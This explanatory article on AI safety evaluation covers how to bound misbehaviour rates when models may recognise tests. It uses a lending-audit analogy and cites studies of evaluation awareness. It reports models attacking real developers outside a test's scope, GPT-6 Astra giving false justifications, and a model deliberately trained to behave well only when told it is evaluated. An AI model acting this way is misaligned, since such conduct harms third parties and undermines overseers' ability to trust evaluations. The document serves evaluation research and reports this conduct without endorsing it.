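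To bound the misbehaviour rate in runs where the model was unaware of being tested, the evaluator needs some idea of how many such runs there were. Suppose calibration shows that there were at least 400. For example, the evaluator might have asked the model after each run whether it had been a test, and taken the 600 yes answers as an upper limit on the number of runs where it was aware. The misbehaviour rate in the unaware runs is then at most 20 / 400 = 5.0%, which is the rate if there were only 400 of them and all 20 misbehaviours occurred there. The rate is zero if the model was aware each time it misbehaved.

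| What the evaluator assumes | Misbehaviour rate when unaware |
|---|---|
| Every silent run was unaware | 2.2% |
| At least 400 runs were unaware | 0–5.0% |
| Also, silent aware runs misbehave no more often than unaware runs | 2.2–5.0% |
| Instead, aware runs as a whole misbehave no more often than unaware runs | 2.0–5.0% |

The last two rows differ because the model did not misbehave in any of the 100 runs with remarks, which lowers the average for all aware runs. For example, the model could have misbehaved in 8 of 400 unaware runs (2.0%) and 12 of 500 silent aware runs (2.4%). The rate across all 600 aware runs would then be 2.0%, so this case satisfies the weaker assumption but not the stronger one.

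Better calibration mostly lowers the upper limit of the range. If the evaluator could show only that the model was unaware in 200 runs, the upper limit would be 10%. The lower limit stays at zero unless the model was unaware in at least 881 of the 900 silent runs, because otherwise all 20 misbehaviours could have occurred in silent runs where it was aware. Because 20 is a small count, allowing for sampling error would also raise the upper limit from 5% to about 7%.

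### Two Claude models in the same test

The range can be informative when misbehaviour is common. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to get malicious code into the software of a real developer unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, the AI Security Institute's report on the incident, then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. It raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified the exercise as one 45% of the time when asked about its purpose.

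If at most 45% of runs were aware, at least 55% were unaware. Even if Mythos 5 attacked in every aware run, those runs would account for at most 45 points of the 60% attack rate, so it attacked in at least 15 / 55 = 27% of the unaware runs. If it attacked no more often when aware, it attacked in at least 60% of the unaware runs. Järviniemi and colleagues don't calculate this range, and it relies on Mythos 5's answers about the purpose of the test. "Unaware" also has a narrow meaning here, since the model knew throughout that it was in a hacking challenge.

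The later Claude Opus 5.5 made no such attempt in 300 runs, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often. If the model was unaware in all 300 runs, zero attempts would rule out, at 95% confidence, rates above about 1%. If it was unaware in only 30, a rate of nearly 10% would still be plausible. If it was unaware in none, the result has no bearing on unaware behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

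### Do models behave better when they suspect a test?

The 2.2% floor depends on the model misbehaving no more often when it is aware of being tested than when it is not. If the model instead misbehaved at least as often in silent aware runs as in unaware ones, 2.2% would be the ceiling and the range would run from 0% to 2.2%.

Several studies suggest that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, compared episodes in which the model's reasoning suggested that it suspected an evaluation with the rest. Each of three open-weight models acted unsafely less often in the suspicious episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, was unsafe in 24% of them and 39% of the others. Donnelly and colleagues summarise similar findings from other studies. Aranguri and Bloom reported in 2026 that models that say they are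 being tested often behave more safely, and Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing sentences about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions.

Other studies find little effect. Donnelly and colleagues report that when Knecht and colleagues (2026) also added and removed such sentences in open-weight reasoning models, the models' answers changed little or not at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. These results don't necessarily conflict with Schoen and colleagues', because the models and behaviours were different.

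The comparison in *SayDo* doesn't show that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because a blatant hazard might make a model both suspect a test and refuse. This isn't a problem for the floor, whose assumption concerns only how often each kind of run goes wrong, whatever the reason. But these comparisons use stated awareness, and the evaluator in the invented case already knows that the runs with remarks went well. The evaluator still can't tell from a transcript how the model behaves when it recognises a test and doesn't say so.

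### When the model thinks nothing is real

A model may also behave worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models which detect a test sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests for this reason. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of awareness, which can both occur in a single run. Simulation awareness may make a test overstate misbehaviour, while awareness that the test is about alignment may make it understate misbehaviour.

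The kind of test a model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divided remarks by the open model Qwen3-32B into those about a test of its abilities and those about a test of its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that the right thing might be to refuse but that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. An evaluator who groups both beliefs as "aware" could find no average effect because two large, opposite effects cancel out.

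GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case so far. In Järviniemi and colleagues' 300 runs, it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% (about 96) and stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% (about 267). In the roughly 33 runs where it did not state this, the published totals are consistent with any attack rate from 0% to 100%. The Institute has the transcripts and can count the attacks in those runs, but with so few runs, a rate near 32% would have a standard error of about 8 points.

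It is not clear that Astra attacked because it thought the targets were simulated. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found that Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another. Some of the evidence it gave was false. It once said a file fingerprint was synthetic because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the fingerprint had 64. The researchers suggest that Astra's claim that the targets were simulated may have been a justification for the attack and not its cause. When they added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The environment was just as artificial, so thinking it was fake can't have been enough on its own to make Astra attack.

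### Experiments that change what the model believes

Researchers can avoid comparing different kinds of run by keeping the task the same and changing whether the model believes it is being tested. Several methods do this, and each estimates a slightly different quantity.

Models on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary from just before the original attack, adding up to 16 facts showing that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly about the situation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

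This experiment estimates the effect of evidence about the target, which changed Mythos 5's answers when it was asked but hardly changed its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as an explanation, meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They also found that the longer the model carried on, the more often it said the developer was simulated. Alternatively, a model's answer to a direct question may be a poor guide to what it believes while working. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that a stated belief explains the behaviour that follows it.

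Auditors can also state the setting in the prompt. Jonnalagadda (2026) studied such framing, along with test cues already present in benchmark prompts, in 32,170 runs. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, the author's summary, reports that the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than remarks in the model's reasoning did. An experiment that adds a statement to the prompt measures the effect of that statement, much as a name swap measures the effect of a name. The model may not believe the statement. Real users rarely begin by saying that they aren't running a test, so saying so could itself look suspicious.

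Schoen et al. and Knecht et al. instead edited the reasoning, which estimates the effect of written remarks about being tested. Deleting the sentence "this looks like a test" may not remove the recognition that produced it. The small effects Knecht et al. found are therefore good evidence that the remarks matter little in the models they studied, but weaker evidence about awareness that the model doesn't write down.

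The last approach, called steering, adjusts the model's internal activity directly. Abdelnabi and Salem found a pattern of activity related to test awareness and pushed models towards or away from it. Donnelly and colleagues report that this changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Steering also worked in a case where the correct result was known, because researchers had trained the model to write an optional kind of code annotation only during evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues report that pushing this earlier model's activity towards deployment reduced the annotations.

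Steering estimates how an altered model behaves. It may change more than the model's awareness of being tested, and strong steering can break the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings. Steering away from the test direction didn't consistently lower stated awareness, mainly because the models rarely mentioned tests even without steering. The researchers therefore couldn't confirm from the text that they had made a model less aware, which is the change an auditor would want.

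### Estimating the unaware rate from two versions of a test

Evaluators can also estimate the unaware rate itself with an experiment, by the method that recovered the lender's approval rates from two surnames. In an invented example, an evaluator runs two versions of a scenario 10,000 times each. One contains careless details such as placeholder company names, while the other is more realistic. The model is aware in 70% of the careless runs and 30% of the realistic ones, and it misbehaves in 1.6% and 2.4% respectively. Let x be its misbehaviour rate when aware and y its rate when unaware. If both rates are the same in the two versions, then

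0.7x + 0.3y = 1.6%

0.3x + 0.7y = 2.4%

which gives x = 1% and y = 3%.

The evaluator doesn't know the true shares of 70% and 30%, only how often the model mentions a test. Suppose it does so in half of its aware runs in both versions, so that 35% and 15% of runs contain a remark. As remarks fall from 35% to 15%, misbehaviour rises from 1.6% to 2.4%, and extending this line to zero remarks gives 3% again. The answer would be the same if the model mentioned a third or a tenth of the tests it recognised, provided the fraction is the same in both versions and it makes no false remarks. The method can therefore work even with a proxy that misses most aware runs.

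This method needs many runs. The standard error of the 3% estimate would be about 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 runs per version and 0.9 with 1,000. The bigger risk is that the realistic version also makes misbehaviour more tempting, which would make the estimate too high. Changing only details unrelated to the task would reduce this risk, and a third version would provide a partial check, since its result should fall on the same line as the other two.

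### Why test behaviour alone cannot identify a disposition

All these methods need something besides the model's behaviour in one fixed kind of test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a theorem that explains why. It concerns a model's disposition, meaning how it would act in every possible situation, and it has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of situations.
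2. The model's actions can depend on a signal, z, that is correlated with being in a test.
3. At least two different dispositions lead to the same actions throughout the test and to different actions somewhere outside it.

Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test behaviour can tell the two dispositions apart. The proof is short. For a given signal z, the probability of a transcript is a product over its steps:

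P(transcript | z) = product of [P(test input | transcript so far) × P(action | transcript so far, z)]

The first factor is the same for both dispositions because the evaluator's procedure sets it, and the second is the same by the third assumption. Averaging over z then gives every transcript the same probability under either disposition, so repeating the test would not help distinguish them, however many times it was run. The auditor of the town's lender had the same problem, because the two lenders produced identical files.

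The third assumption is close to the conclusion itself, so the theorem is less surprising than it may sound. The theorem holds for any system tested in only some situations, whether or not the system can recognise a test. The important question is whether real models could satisfy the assumption. To show that one can, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on roughly 1,500 examples to answer "refuse" when told in its system prompt that it was being evaluated and "comply" when told that it was deployed. It did so on every new request, so an evaluator who used only the evaluation prompt would have seen only refusals.

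The switch often failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. The model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and usually gave no valid label. The experiment shows that such a model can exist and can be made on purpose with few resources, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that well-behaved models are deceiving anyone, or that testing is useless. Tests can still find failures and measure behaviour in the situations they cover.

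The paper also limits how far behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. If I is the information that the model's inputs carry about which setting it is in, then

difference in the rate of any behaviour ≤ √(2 × I)

I is zero if the inputs reveal nothing, and about 0.69 if they always reveal the setting. At 0.02, the rates can differ by at most 20 points, but an evaluator would have to reduce I to 0.00005 to guarantee a difference of no more than 1 point. Current tests are far from that. Suppose a model spotted tests as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did on EvalDetectBench, wrongly flagging 20% of real conversations, and misbehaved only in conversations it didn't flag. It would misbehave in 80% of real conversations but only about 19% of evaluations.

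The bound gives evaluators a reason to make tests harder to recognise, because a model can't treat a test differently if it can't detect it. The bound does not predict that any model will treat tests differently.

### Where the comparison with lending breaks down

Fair-lending examiners can estimate borrowers' race from census tables of surnames and addresses, but auditors have no comparable data on whether a model believes it is being tested. They have to get the figure of 400 unaware runs by asking the model, reading its internal activity or studying a specially trained related model. Nobody has measured the error rates of these methods on the model in question, so the 5.0% ceiling is less secure than the calculation alone would imply.

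A model's belief can also form either before or after the behaviour starts. A borrower's race comes before the loan decision, but Mythos 5 may have concluded that its target was simulated because it was already attacking. If so, grouping runs by belief partly groups them by behaviour, and the difference between the groups is not an effect of belief.

Lenders can adapt to an audit method, as Greenwald and colleagues showed with their model of BISG, but they do so by changing a policy. An AI model can adapt within a single run, and its successors may learn about the tests from published descriptions. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that what models learn in training about how evaluations work can make them behave more safely, even when their reasoning never mentions a test.

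In some tests, the model may recognise every run as a test. The evaluator then can't measure how it behaves when unaware, just as a lender with no Black applicants has no approval rate for Black applicants. No statistical method can fix this, so the evaluator has to build a more convincing test. Souly and colleagues gave their simulator tools for producing correct file fingerprints and let it rewind when the model spotted a mistake. In Järviniemi and colleagues' later runs of the evaluation, Astra still usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

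Finally, evaluators usually study invented situations, whereas an examiner studies real loan applications. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes for awareness respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks, so test prompts evidently differ from ordinary ones in format as well as in what the model believes about them. Test prompts also offer far more chances to misbehave. If a model misbehaves in 5% of unaware runs in a scenario that real users create once in 100,000 conversations, that scenario would lead to misbehaviour in one real conversation in 2 million. The unaware rate therefore does not predict how often a model will cause harm in ordinary use, though it is useful for comparing models or judging how they handle a dangerous situation.

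### Checking against deployment

Evaluators have two advantages over lending examiners. They can assign settings at random, as in the two-version experiment, and the company that runs the model can compare its test results with the model's behaviour after release.

The simplest comparison is of how often a model's outputs mention being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate for the model Beam in its developer's safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. Judging by these remarks alone, the other tests don't seem unusually artificial to the model.

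Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI went further and compared the behaviour itself in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and again in real traffic after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The model mentioned tests about as rarely in the simulated conversations as in real ones, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

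When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model only where rates had changed substantially. Its worst forecast was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which it put at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimated that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

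This approach doesn't require anyone to know what the model believes. The theorem's third assumption also no longer holds for any two dispositions that act differently in ordinary conversations, because the evaluator observes those conversations. An outside auditor can instead use public chat collections such as WildChat, which Williams and colleagues found less accurate but still informative.

Even so, models sometimes suspect they are being tested in real conversations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal traffic, where nothing was simulated. Sampling ordinary traffic is also a poor way to find rare catastrophic behaviour. If a model would do something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1.3 million would have an 88% chance of containing no example.
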